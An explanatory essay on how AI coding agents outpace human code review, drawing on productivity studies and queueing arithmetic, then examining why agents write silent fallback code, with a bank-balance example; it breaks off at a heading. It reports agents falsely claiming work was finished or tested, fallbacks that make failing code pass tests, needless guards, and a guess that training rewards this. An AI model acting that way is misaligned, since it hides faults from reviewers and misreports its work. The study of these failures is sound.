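# How AI coding tools can produce code faster than people can check it

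## What do coding agents do, and what is code review for?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task in ordinary language, edits files, runs commands and delivers a finished change with little human guidance. In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves a proposed change. Software teams have used some form of review since the 1970s so that a person checks what goes into their products. Agents now write changes faster than people can read them, so some code reaches users without anyone having understood it.

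### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop wants a box at its checkout where customers can type a discount code. The shop's software is a codebase, a collection of text files, often thousands, that hold the program's instructions. A programmer who takes the job has to find the file that adds up the basket and the one that draws the checkout page. She then makes a branch, a separate copy of the codebase where she can work without disturbing the live shop, and writes perhaps forty new lines to draw the box, look up the discount code in a list of current offers, and take the discount off the total.

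She also writes tests, which are small pieces of code that run other code with a known input and compare the result with the expected answer. One test might put £40 of goods in a basket, enter a code for 10% off and check that the total is £36. Another might enter an expired code and check that the total is still £40. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, so if nobody writes one for a customer who enters two codes at once, the tests can all pass even if the shop charges that customer the wrong amount.

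The code also has to handle failures. Suppose the list of offers is on another computer, and that computer does not respond. The lookup raises an exception, a signal that an operation has failed, which stops the program unless other code catches it. The programmer could catch the exception and tell the customer that the shop cannot check codes at the moment. Or she could catch it and continue with a discount of zero. That would be fallback code, a second path that runs when the intended one fails, and the customer would pay full price with no sign that anything had broken. Someone who knows the business has to choose between these two options.

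When the work is ready, she opens a pull request. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, describes this as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. The pull request gathers her description, the history of her edits, the results of automatic checks and the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old files with the new. The checks run the tests and often static analysis, which inspects code without running it and can catch, for instance, a value that the program calculates but never uses. A colleague reads the diff and comments on particular lines, perhaps asking why a total rounds down when the rest of the shop rounds to the nearest penny. She answers or fixes the code, and the colleague looks again.

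After approval, somebody merges the change into the shared codebase, and the shop releases it to customers. If the change causes problems, the team can revert it, which means undoing it after the merge. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* covers reverting, as well as a setting that merges a pull request automatically once it meets the team's requirements. With that setting on, code can be merged without a person reading it unless the team has made reading a requirement.

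A coding agent goes through the same stages but does most of the work itself. Someone describes the discount box in a sentence or two. The agent searches the codebase for the checkout, edits the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, repeating this until it stops. It then opens the pull request and describes what it changed and checked. The person who asked may not see any of the code until then. A coding assistant only suggests code while a person writes, so someone has at least seen each suggestion.

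### The purposes of review

Code review was originally a much heavier procedure. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection, traces the formal practice to Fagan's 1976 work at IBM. The paper lists the stages as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and reports that they took up to three percent of a project's effort. The inspection was a long meeting in which a group went through the code line by line. Most teams have since moved to the lighter form described above, where one or two colleagues comment through a web page in their own time.

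Most people would say that code review is for finding defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft as they reviewed code, then surveyed 873 programmers there about their motives. Finding defects came first for 44% of the programmers, and code improvement came first for 39%. Code improvement meant making code more readable or consistent without correcting any error. Managers also wanted review to ensure that nobody could slip in a change "secretly".

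Review also keeps the design coherent. Suppose the discount code calculates its own total instead of calling the shop's existing price function. Customers notice nothing at first, but when the tax rules change a year later and a programmer updates the price function, discounted orders still use the old rate. Programmers call the future cost of design shortcuts left in a codebase technical debt. In a book chapter on its own practice, Google describes a system of approvals that addresses this problem. A colleague confirms that the change is correct and comprehensible. An "owner" of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there, and considers whether the team can maintain it and whether it adds to the debt. Someone qualified in the programming language checks the style. One person usually fills all three roles, but may still reject a bug-free change as an owner because it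 would be hard to maintain.

The remaining purpose is to spread knowledge of the system among the people who maintain it. For *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues interviewed the early Google employee who introduced review at the company. The employee recalled that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that a further hope was for more than one person to be familiar with every piece. Finding bugs was considered a bonus. This is one person's memory, but the company's own chapter also ranks comprehensibility above correctness among the benefits.

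How much knowledge review spreads is harder to establish. In the Microsoft survey, only 8% ranked knowledge transfer first. Yet all but one of the interviewees mentioned learning as a reason for reviewing without being asked about it, so the ranking probably understates how much people value it. Sadowski and colleagues tried to measure the effect by counting files, and found that Google engineers had seen clearly more files than they had edited, though an engineer can see a file without understanding it.

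How much of code review can be automated depends partly on what it is for. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, points out that handing all of it to machines would begin to look inevitable if review existed only to find defects. But if review also teaches junior engineers and gives a team joint ownership of its system, even a flawless automatic reviewer would not do the whole job.

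### Why review used to keep up

This arrangement worked for decades without much strain, which Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes to "a happy accident of relative speed". A senior engineer could read a change in less time than a junior needed to write it, so reviewers kept pace with authors, and the team also learned how the system fitted together by reading one another's work. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, while people read no faster than before. The slowest step has become getting a person confident that the change is right. Osmani uses agents to sort incoming pull requests and does not present this as a case against them.

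Keeping review fast took deliberate work, so "accident" is the wrong word, though the argument is broadly sound. Google pressed its developers to send small changes and expected reviewers to reply quickly. Sadowski and colleagues examined logs of about nine million changes made there between 2014 and 2016, and found that the median change modified 24 lines and needed one reviewer. A team that let its programmers submit two thousand lines at a time would have had trouble with review long before it used coding agents.

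Not everyone could read changes quickly. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and interviewees named understanding the change as their main difficulty. Reviewers dealt with this partly by talking to the author in person, which they did in somewhere between 20% and 40% of cases. So besides skill, the senior engineer's speed depended on familiarity with the codebase, much of it built up by writing and reviewing earlier changes, and on an author who could explain the reasoning. Agent-written code can weaken both. The person who submits it may not know why it was written that way, and a reviewer who skims this month's changes will know less about the system when reviewing next month's.

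### From autocomplete to agents

The tools reached this point in stages. eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development*, a survey by the EU agency that runs large IT systems for justice and security, begins with Microsoft's IntelliSense, which at least thirty years ago could complete a half-typed name using the grammar of the programming language. In the late 2000s, statistical methods improved the ranking of these suggestions. A larger change came in 2020 with IntelliCode Compose, a completion tool that used the same kind of neural network as today's chatbots and was trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. Chat tools followed, and programmers could then describe a problem in words and ask for options instead of searching a question-and-answer site such as Stack Overflow.

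Early chat tools used one file at a time. Later ones could take in a whole codebase, which made their answers more accurate and let them attempt harder problems. Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, as part of a wave of coding agents that also includes Devin, Amp and one inside the Cursor editor. According to eu-LISA, agents are more autonomous than the older assistants because they carry out a series of steps by themselves and use other software along the way, rather than responding to a single prompt.

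At the end of 2026, an agent working alone can finish a software task that would take a skilled person a working day or more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses this ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert hours) at which a model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon on software tasks rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The twelve-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model's limits. Measurement still seems to be a problem, since the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities "are getting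 harder to measure".

Agents also work in teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a thousand agents reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The job took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations, which move existing programs to new underlying technology, that would otherwise have been infeasible. The proof was unusually well suited to fast work by machines, because a proof-checking program can verify every step and nobody needs to read them all. The code for a shop's checkout has no such checker. Its tests cover only the cases that someone wrote down, so whoever reads the code has to check the rest.

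Some people have stopped reading the code that AI tools write. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by prompting, while reading little or none of the resulting code. He had weekend projects in mind. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends the method only for disposable software with a small audience. It distinguishes vibe coding from "agentic programming", in which agents write all the code but programmers still review it and care about its structure.

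The boundary between vibe coding and serious work has been hard to maintain. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) said that for serious work he would never commit code he could not explain to somebody else. Fourteen months later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026), a programmer with 25 years' experience, admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even of production code. He compares the agent to another team in a large company, whose service he would use without reading its source code. The comparison is uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. Each unread change that turns out well also makes it easier to skip reviewing the next, so the habit can grow until an unread change causes a problem.

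### Four problems

Careful reading is the main defence against four kinds of problem in agent-written code, which the discount box can illustrate. The agent may add needless fallbacks, such as the discount of zero when the list of offers is unavailable, so that a fault produces wrong prices and no alarm. It may duplicate existing code by writing a second price calculation that will diverge from the original. It may deliver a feature that does not work. The box might accept a code but leave the total unchanged, while the tests pass because they check only that the box is there. The agent may also falsely claim to have finished work, for example by saying it tested expired codes when it did not.

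Tool makers know these faults well enough to write guidance about them. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for when a coding agent duplicates existing code or stops before the work is done.

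## How far has code production outrun human review?

Reading the code can catch these problems only if a team has time to do it. A team's review capacity is the number of changes it can review properly in a given time. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first approximation of what happens when agents send a team more changes but its capacity stays the same.

### A queue of pull requests

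Suppose a team can review m = 100 pull requests in a 40-hour week, and new ones arrive at an average rate of a per week. In the simplest model, pull requests arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and the team reviews one pull request at a time. The average time from submission to the end of review is then 1/(m − a) weeks.

When 75 pull requests arrive each week, the average one takes 1/25 of a week, or 1.6 working hours, to get through review. Reading takes only 24 minutes of that, and the rest is waiting. Pull requests have to wait even though the team is idle a quarter of the time, because sometimes several arrive together or one arrives during a long review.

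The formula follows from how often the line grows and shrinks. Let p(n) be the share of the time that exactly n pull requests are waiting or under review. Over a long period, the line grows from n to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n, so a × p(n) = m × p(n + 1). Each share is therefore a/m times the one before it, and the average number in the line is a/(m − a). Dividing this by the arrival rate gives the average time each pull request spends in the line.

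At 75 arrivals a week, an average of three pull requests are in the queue. At 92, the average is 11.5, so 23% more work has tripled the average time, to 5 hours. At 102, there is no stable average, and the backlog grows without limit, but slowly. Two extra pull requests a week add up to about a hundred in a year, which is one week's work for the whole team, so a team could be over its limit for months before anyone was sure of it.

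Real teams differ from this model in ways that mostly make delays longer. The model's reviewers are interchangeable, but suppose each of four people knows only one part of the codebase and can review 25 changes a week. If the work is split evenly, a change takes an average of 6.4 hours to get through review when 75 arrive each week, instead of 1.6, and 20 hours when 92 arrive. In the model, each change also needs only one review, whereas real reviewers often send changes back. Reviewers usually write code too, so they add to the queue as well as reducing it.

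People also react to a backlog, so a real one seldom grows forever. They may skim, approve without reading, stop opening new pull requests, or give up coding time to review, and the important question is which of these they do.

### More code, and how much more software?

The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a working paper by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Jellyfish combines personnel records, activity on GitHub and similar sites, calendars, usage logs from three AI coding tools, and records from Jira, a program where teams list tasks and mark them resolved. With these data, the economists could follow work from the first edit to the finished task.

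Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in March and a similar firm adopts them in September. The economists compare how the first firm's output changes after March with how the second firm's changes over the same months, and repeat this across hundreds of firms. The comparison is valid only if the early adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same path as that of firms that adopted later or never. They defend this assumption on the grounds that the security checks, legal approval and pilots involved in purchasing take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they began a big push for new features.

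The figures differ between the paper's several versions. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, and the November version covers 655. The November results given here come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the study, gives the same sample as the November version.

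| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | up 30% | up 44% |
| Pull requests | up 23% | up 35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | no significant rise | up 13.7% (borderline) |
| Time in review | up 49% | up 56.1% (submission to approval) |
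| Comments per pull request | up 35% | up 38.6% |

A team that started with 75 pull requests a week would receive 92 under the August estimate and 102 under the November one. Both estimates are averages for whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools, so heavy users probably increased their output by more. Coding assistants had much smaller effects, raising lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5% in the August version, and neither increase was statistically significant.

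The paper measures finished work mainly by resolved issues, because a team resolves an issue once the code is running in the product. In the August version, the estimated effect of agents was small, positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% of the baseline. Completed epics, which are whole projects or features, showed the same pattern. Teams with agents might have taken on bigger tasks, which a count of issues would miss, so the economists trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average prediction did not change.

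The August version reached the press in October, under headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). That headline is too strong given the November figures, whose central estimate for resolved issues, 13.7%, is slightly above the top of the August version's range. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that agents improved, because the set of firms and the months covered also changed. But in both versions, much of the extra code does not turn into finished work. In the November version, finished work grew by about a third as much as code did.

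### Slower reviews by people who know the code

The extra work piled up in review. According to the August paper's abstract, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. The following figures deserve some caution because they come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article based on the paper. Reviewers asked for changes on 13% of pull requests before adoption and about 25% afterwards.

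The November version divides the delay in two. Woodruff reports that pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and that the review took 58.5% longer. Both increases exceed the 56.1% increase for the two combined, so the three figures presumably come from separate estimates. The wait for a reviewer explains only some of the delay. Reviewers also took longer to finish with each change once they had started, and may have spent more time on it.

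Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. In the November version, Woodruff writes, the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. These percentages apply to different starting amounts. For example, an engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing would now spend about 15.5 and 7, so review would have absorbed roughly half of the time that agents saved. The actual hours will vary from firm to firm.

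In 82.8% of the reviews in the November data, the reviewer was already familiar with the code. Woodruff argues from this that firms cannot solve the problem just by hiring, because review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. That fits Bacchelli and Bird's finding about unfamiliar files. A new employee needs months to become familiar with a codebase, and agents can keep adding code to it during that time.

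In an extreme case reported by Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer whom the economists interviewed could make many changes quickly, but only one senior colleague had permission to approve them, and that colleague could review the work about once a week. Another senior engineer at the company with time to spare could not have helped without the same permission.

The typical firm in the study's data reads changes more slowly and comments on them more. After reading the study, Woodruff withdrew a claim made two days earlier that most teams facing a flood of changes approve them without much thought. Woodruff also says that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be better organised than most, so rubber-stamping could still be common elsewhere.

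### More changes, or worse drafts?

Reviews could take longer because there are more changes to review or because each change needs more correction. Pipeline Mag favours the second explanation. The August version found no significant change in the size of pull requests, but reviewers asked for revisions nearly twice as often. The article concludes that hiring more reviewers would address the wrong cause.

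The increase in volume alone could account for the longer delay, even if the code were as good as before. In the simple queue, a team working at 59% of its capacity would see its average review time rise by 49% if arrivals rose by 23%. Those two increases are the August figures.

Higher volume doesn't easily explain the increase in comments and revision requests, because those figures are per pull request. Reviewers have no obvious reason to find more problems in each pull request when the queue is longer, and if anything, they would find fewer when hurried. The pull requests themselves, or how people review them, must also have changed.

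Worse drafts could do a lot of damage to a queue. Suppose the team's limit of 100 a week counts readings, and that each reading has a probability r of ending in a request for changes, after which the pull request comes back to be read again. Handling 75 pull requests then takes 75/(1 − r) readings. At the old rate of 13%, that is 86 readings a week, which the team can manage. At 25% it is exactly 100, and the team has reached its limit without receiving a single extra pull request. (A second reading is usually quicker than the first, so this exaggerates the effect.)

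But requests for revision could increase even if the code is no worse. The same junior engineer told the economists that, after AI-generated changes had caused outages, the company began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code. Stricter rules like this would produce more comments and revisions even if the drafts had not changed. Reviewers may also ask more questions when the person who submitted a change did not write it and cannot explain it. And agents may lead people to attempt jobs they would previously have left alone, and those jobs could be harder to get right.

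In the economists' model, AI can create a bottleneck at review by raising the quantity of code or by lowering its quality, but the firm-level averages do not separate the two. Most likely, the larger number of changes explains part of the wait, while lower quality or greater wariness explains the heavier reviews. Pipeline Mag goes too far in dismissing extra reviewers. A team with worse drafts still clears them faster if it has more people who can read them, although it has to keep paying those people until the drafts improve.

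### Two projections to 2031

According to Woodruff's summary, the November version ends with a simulation of the next five years under two scenarios. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

In the first scenario, faster coding frees time that the firm can move into review, but output levels off once review becomes the bottleneck, however fast coding gets. The scenarios show how much depends on review, but they are weak forecasts because they extend a few years of data through a period in which the tools are changing quickly. They also cover only two possibilities. Review might speed up by half as much as coding, or firms might decide that some changes need no human review.

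Woodruff worries about the pressure that the larger number will create. A manager who compares 341% with 58% will want faster reviews. The company can speed them up by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by approving more changes automatically and setting targets for time to approval. Both policies reduce the average approval time, but it may take months to find out whether anybody still understands the code.

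### Meta, GitHub and CircleCI

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes submitted per developer each month rose 51% in a year, and attributes over 80% of that increase to agents. The number of significant lines in each change that a person submitted and merged also rose, by 105.9%. If both figures applied to the same changes, each developer would now be sending about three times as many lines to review.

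Meta had previously kept review times acceptable by adding capacity and improving its tools. Now the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting for review. Adams and colleagues do not say how far the share has fallen. They all work at Meta, and they use these figures to explain why the company built a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. They compared one year with the next and had no comparison group of developers without agents, so other changes at the company could have contributed to the delays.

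Code changes at Meta doubled in size, whereas the August data from Jellyfish show no significant growth in pull requests. Meta's experience may be unusual because it is a very large company with its own tools. It also gives agents a lot of routine maintenance, such as removing unused code. One internal agent was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revision. People still had to revise the other 1,200 or so each week, even though Meta had chosen the tasks because they were well defined.

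Among individual developers, the gap between code and finished software is wider still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched more than 100,000 GitHub users with similar developers and followed them as they took up AI tools. With all three generations of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of edits. They started 50% more projects than they otherwise would have, but published only 30% more releases, versions meant for users. The economists attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process. Review is one of them, though a person working alone on GitHub often has no reviewer. Deciding what to build or testing it with users can also delay a release.

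The problem also appears in the automatic checks that CircleCI runs on other firms' code. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* summarises the company's analysis of 28 million workflows, each of which is one run of a team's checks. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, which holds the shared codebase, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

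The 59% counts runs of the automatic checks, though people often misquote it as growth in work on feature branches, which hold unfinished changes. An agent that submits a faulty change and then corrects it four times sets off five runs. Subtracting the 7% from the 59% would also be a mistake, because a few very busy teams can push up the total while the typical team merges less than before. Based on CircleCI's numbers, much of the extra activity seems to stop before it reaches the shared codebase, some of it because the automatic checks fail before a reviewer has to spend any time on it.

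In a survey sponsored by an AI review company, 45% of managers and engineers named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

### Reviews in open-source projects

Volunteers run many open-source projects and can't be reassigned to review the way a firm's employees can, and the evidence from these projects is different. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which looks like the rubber-stamping that Woodruff expected.

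Awan also tracked 228 developers in projects where agents were not active and found the same changes, so agents in a project do not seem to have caused them. But developers in this second group may have used AI tools privately or reviewed agents' work elsewhere, and the general trend could itself be related to AI. Still, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made agents look responsible for a decline that also happened where they were not active.

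Open-source projects also still review most of what agents submit. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) measured the share of pull requests that public GitHub projects handled without review. For agents' pull requests, that share fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's. Projects seem to have decided which reviews to skip based on risk, skipping them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but 25% of their bug fixes. These figures count any recorded review, even a one-word approval, so they don't measure how thoroughly the code was checked.

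Together with the Jellyfish data, this suggests that review has slowed at firms and perhaps become shallower in open source. What reviewers miss and whether more failures occur after merging are separate questions.

### Older figures still in circulation

Some much larger numbers come from correlations. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?*, which used data from more than 500 companies, reports that full adoption of AI coding tools was associated with a 113% increase in the number of pull requests teams completed, and that AI-assisted pull requests were 18% larger. Chen and Stratton, who also used Jellyfish data, found a 23% increase in their August version and no significant change in size. The two analyses measure adoption differently and cover different periods, but study design probably explains most of the gap. Companies that fully adopt AI may have been growing faster already,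 and a correlation can't separate that growth from the effect of the tools.

Figures from Faros AI, another analytics company, show that in 2025 developers who used AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. Code Board's *The Review Bottleneck* repeats these figures without naming their source. They were an early sign that the delay was moving to review. The same caution applies to them, because they too compare heavier users of AI with lighter ones, and they describe the tools of 2025.

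At the other extreme, *AI Coding Tools* describes a study of 400 companies between November 2024 and February 2026 in which AI use rose by 65% but completed pull requests rose by only 10%. This small effect is close to what Chen and Stratton found for assistants, since agents were not yet widely used for much of that period.

In 2025 it was also unclear whether AI sped up coding at all. METR ran a randomised trial that year in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They could use AI tools on about half of the tasks, chosen at random, and took 19% longer on those. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had.

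Because this trial was randomised, it is stronger evidence about cause than any of the vendors' correlations, but it was small and tested tools that are now long out of date. In METR's early 2026 update, developers from the original group instead appeared to finish about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error still included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment.

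## Why do coding models write so many fallbacks, and what do they hide?

Fallback code often gets past a hurried reviewer because it looks like careful work. Here is a Python function that reads the balance of a bank account:

```python
def get_balance(account_id):
    try:
        row = database.find("accounts", account_id)
        return row["balance"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

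The lines under `try` find the account in the database and return its balance. If anything goes wrong there, the `except` line catches the exception and the function returns 0. Programmers call this a broad exception handler, because it catches almost any error, including errors its author never thought of.

### A balance of zero

Suppose the bank runs a program every night that charges £5 to each account with less than £100 in it. Early one morning the database stops responding for four minutes. In that time the program looks up 6,000 accounts, gets a balance of 0 for every one, and sends 6,000 charges to a separate billing system. Then the database recovers and the program finishes as usual.

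This is a silent failure, one that produces no error, so nobody at the bank knows about it yet. Three weeks later, a customer with £2,400 finds the charge on a statement and phones to complain. The clerk sees that the balance has not been below £2,000 all year. A programmer checks the code that decides whom to charge and finds nothing wrong. The original exception would have shown the cause, but the handler discarded it without recording it, so the programmer has nothing to connect the charge to a fault that happened weeks earlier in a different system.

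The charging program could not have protected the customers, because the function returns 0 both for an empty account and for one it failed to read, and later code cannot distinguish the two. Other parts of the bank that use the function have the same problem. When a read fails, the app shows the customer a balance of 0, and cash machines block withdrawals. The average balance in a monthly report comes out slightly too low, and perhaps nobody notices.

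An outage is temporary, but if a programmer renames the database's `balance` column and forgets to update this function, every account will appear empty until somebody works out why. A test that opens a new account and expects a balance of 0 will still pass, because the fallback also returns 0.

The version that fails loudly is shorter:

```python
def get_balance(account_id):
    row = database.find("accounts", account_id)
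    return row["balance"]
```

Now the exception passes up to the code that called the function. If nothing catches it there, the charging program stops at the first account it cannot read and reports the line and the cause. An engineer restarts it once the database is back. The charges go out a few hours late, but no customer pays £5 by mistake.

The whole system doesn't have to crash, either. The code that draws the balance on the app's screen can catch the one error it expects:

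```python
try:
    message = f"£{get_balance(account_id)}"
except DatabaseUnavailable:
    message = "We can't show your balance at the moment."
```

This is a fallback too, but the customer can see that something has failed. A renamed column would raise a different exception, which this code does not catch, so the programmers would soon find out. The screen is also a better place to decide how to handle the failure, because an apology is acceptable there, while the charging program has no acceptable substitute for a real balance.

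### Did the real method run?

A fallback can also mislead the person building the software. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to group a wiki's pages by topic. A good way to do this is the Louvain method, which looks for clusters of pages that have more links to each other than to the rest of the wiki. Goedecke says an agent given a task like this will usually also write a simpler fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the Louvain method fails. The wiki has groups either way, so a tester who looks at them may not know which method produced them.

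This can spoil a comparison between methods. Suppose clustering scores 80 out of 100 when it runs and alphabetical grouping scores 50, but a bug makes clustering fail on 40% of the test wikis and the code falls back to alphabetical grouping. The average score is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. If the wiki's old method scores 70, the tester will reject the new one, although it is better and only needs a bug fixed.

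Goedecke has seen the same habit in other work. If a program sends a request to an AI model, the agent adds a fixed reply for when the request fails. If the program collects data from an outside service, the agent may fill in some of the missing data with placeholders. It also adds a basic keyword check as a fallback for a clever spam detector.

Goedecke thinks this is worst in prototypes, because people trying out an idea tend to look at the results and skip the code. In changes to a live product, programmers can easily remove fallbacks before submitting the pull request only if somebody reads the code first, and even experienced programmers such as Willison no longer read every line that goes into production.

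### When a fallback is right

Live services often need fallbacks. An online shop might show each visitor personal recommendations, and switch to a list of bestsellers when the recommendation service is down. Engineers call this graceful degradation, which means the service keeps running but gets worse in a way they planned. The visitor loses very little, and the bestseller list is still accurate. A well-run shop also records each use of the fallback and alerts an engineer if it happens often.

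The bank's 0 has none of these features. It misstates how much money somebody has, nobody at the bank chose it, and no record shows how often it happens. Yet the code could look almost identical in the two cases. Even the discount of zero in the earlier checkout example could be a sensible policy if the shop had chosen it and told customers that it could not check their codes.

Some of the fallbacks that models add without being asked are reasonable. In one case from *AppForge* (2025), a test of whether AI models can build complete phone apps, GPT-5 added several that went beyond the requirements. If a phone lacked the settings screen that the app tried to open, the app opened its own settings page instead. This failure was likely because Android phones differ a lot between manufacturers. The user would also see a different screen and know that something had changed.

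Whether a safeguard is worth having can depend on a single fact elsewhere in the codebase. For example, code that writes to a file needs protection against collisions only if two parts of the program may write to it at once. Otherwise the protection is unnecessary, but a reviewer still has to work out what it is for.

### How often agents guard against impossible failures

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding models handle this kind of fact. It used 200 pairs of programming tasks, based on 50 open-source projects, in which the two versions of a task differed by one piece of evidence. In a quarter of the pairs, only one version included a fact that made a particular failure impossible. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted every version three times. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts on 96.5% of a separate sample, decided whether the model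 had taken needless precautions.

Even when the fact that ruled out a failure was present, agents guarded against that failure in 30.2% of runs, compared with an average of 39.2% without the fact, so it made only a modest difference. With the fact present, the rate ranged from 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5, the newer and more capable of the two.

These percentages combine fallbacks with other guards and checks, and Luo and colleagues do not say how many were fallbacks. They also based the tasks on situations in which agents had overreacted during real programming sessions, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work. But the comparison between the two versions of each task is strong, because nothing else about the task changed.

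An agent can do this and still pass the tests. Across all the kinds of needless precaution in the study, 92.7% of the runs that contained one passed. Twenty developers rated a sample of passing runs without knowing which model had produced each one or what the judge had decided. They would have accepted, without changes, 78% of the runs that had no needless guards, but only 45% of those that guarded against an impossible failure.

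Tests also tend not to run the fallback code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents and measured which parts of the new code the projects' tests ran. Error-handling code had the worst coverage, with tests missing 86.0% of it in Java and 81.0% in Python. Many of these handlers will therefore first run when something has already gone wrong for a user.

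People don't test this code much either. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) looked at the test suites of 25 Python systems. Among methods (named blocks of code) that raised exceptions during testing, only one call in ten raised one in the median case. The two studies measure different things, so we can't use them to tell whether agents are worse than people at testing for failure.

A silent fallback can also cause trouble for whoever changes the code next. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of some functions from existing projects and had agents rewrite them from a description. They then gave an agent a further task that built on either the agent-written version or the human original. In 405 cases, the agent succeeded with only one of the two versions. When the agent-written version checked its inputs or handled errors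 differently from the original, the odds that the agent succeeded only with the human version were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

The differences they counted included silent fallbacks, defined as code that quietly substitutes a value so the function can continue. The 1.83 also covers extra checks, missing checks and exceptions of a different type, so fallbacks alone could be more or less harmful than that. An AI judge linked 54 of 262 failures directly to a difference between the agent's code and the original.

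### The training explanation

The most popular explanation is that training rewards fallbacks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on passing tests. Goedecke guesses that code with fallbacks succeeds more often, so models learn to include them. Karpathy (2025) also complained that models had become "mortally terrified of exceptions", and asked for better rewards in cases where code raises one. Both were guessing from the outside, and Karpathy admits at the start of his post that he doesn't know what the companies do in training.

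Suppose the main code a model writes fails on a share q of its training tasks, and a default value happens to satisfy the tests in a share s of those failures. The model passes 1 − q of its tasks without fallbacks and 1 − q + qs with them. If q is 20% and s is 10%, fallbacks raise the pass rate from 80% to 82%. That advantage is small, but training repeats it over a huge number of attempts and doesn't penalize the fallback.

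Fallbacks would make the model fail some tasks if the tests sometimes required a loud failure. Let d be the share of tasks that the model would otherwise pass, but in which the fallback hides an exception that the tests demand. The gain is then qs − d. With the same figures as before, a d of 3% would make the gain negative, and training should discourage fallbacks. So the explanation depends on how often training tests check that code fails when it should. If they resemble the test suites in *Exceptional Behaviors*, they may not check this very often, but neither Goedecke nor Karpathy had the figures for any real model.

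### Does reinforcement learning make models follow the grader?

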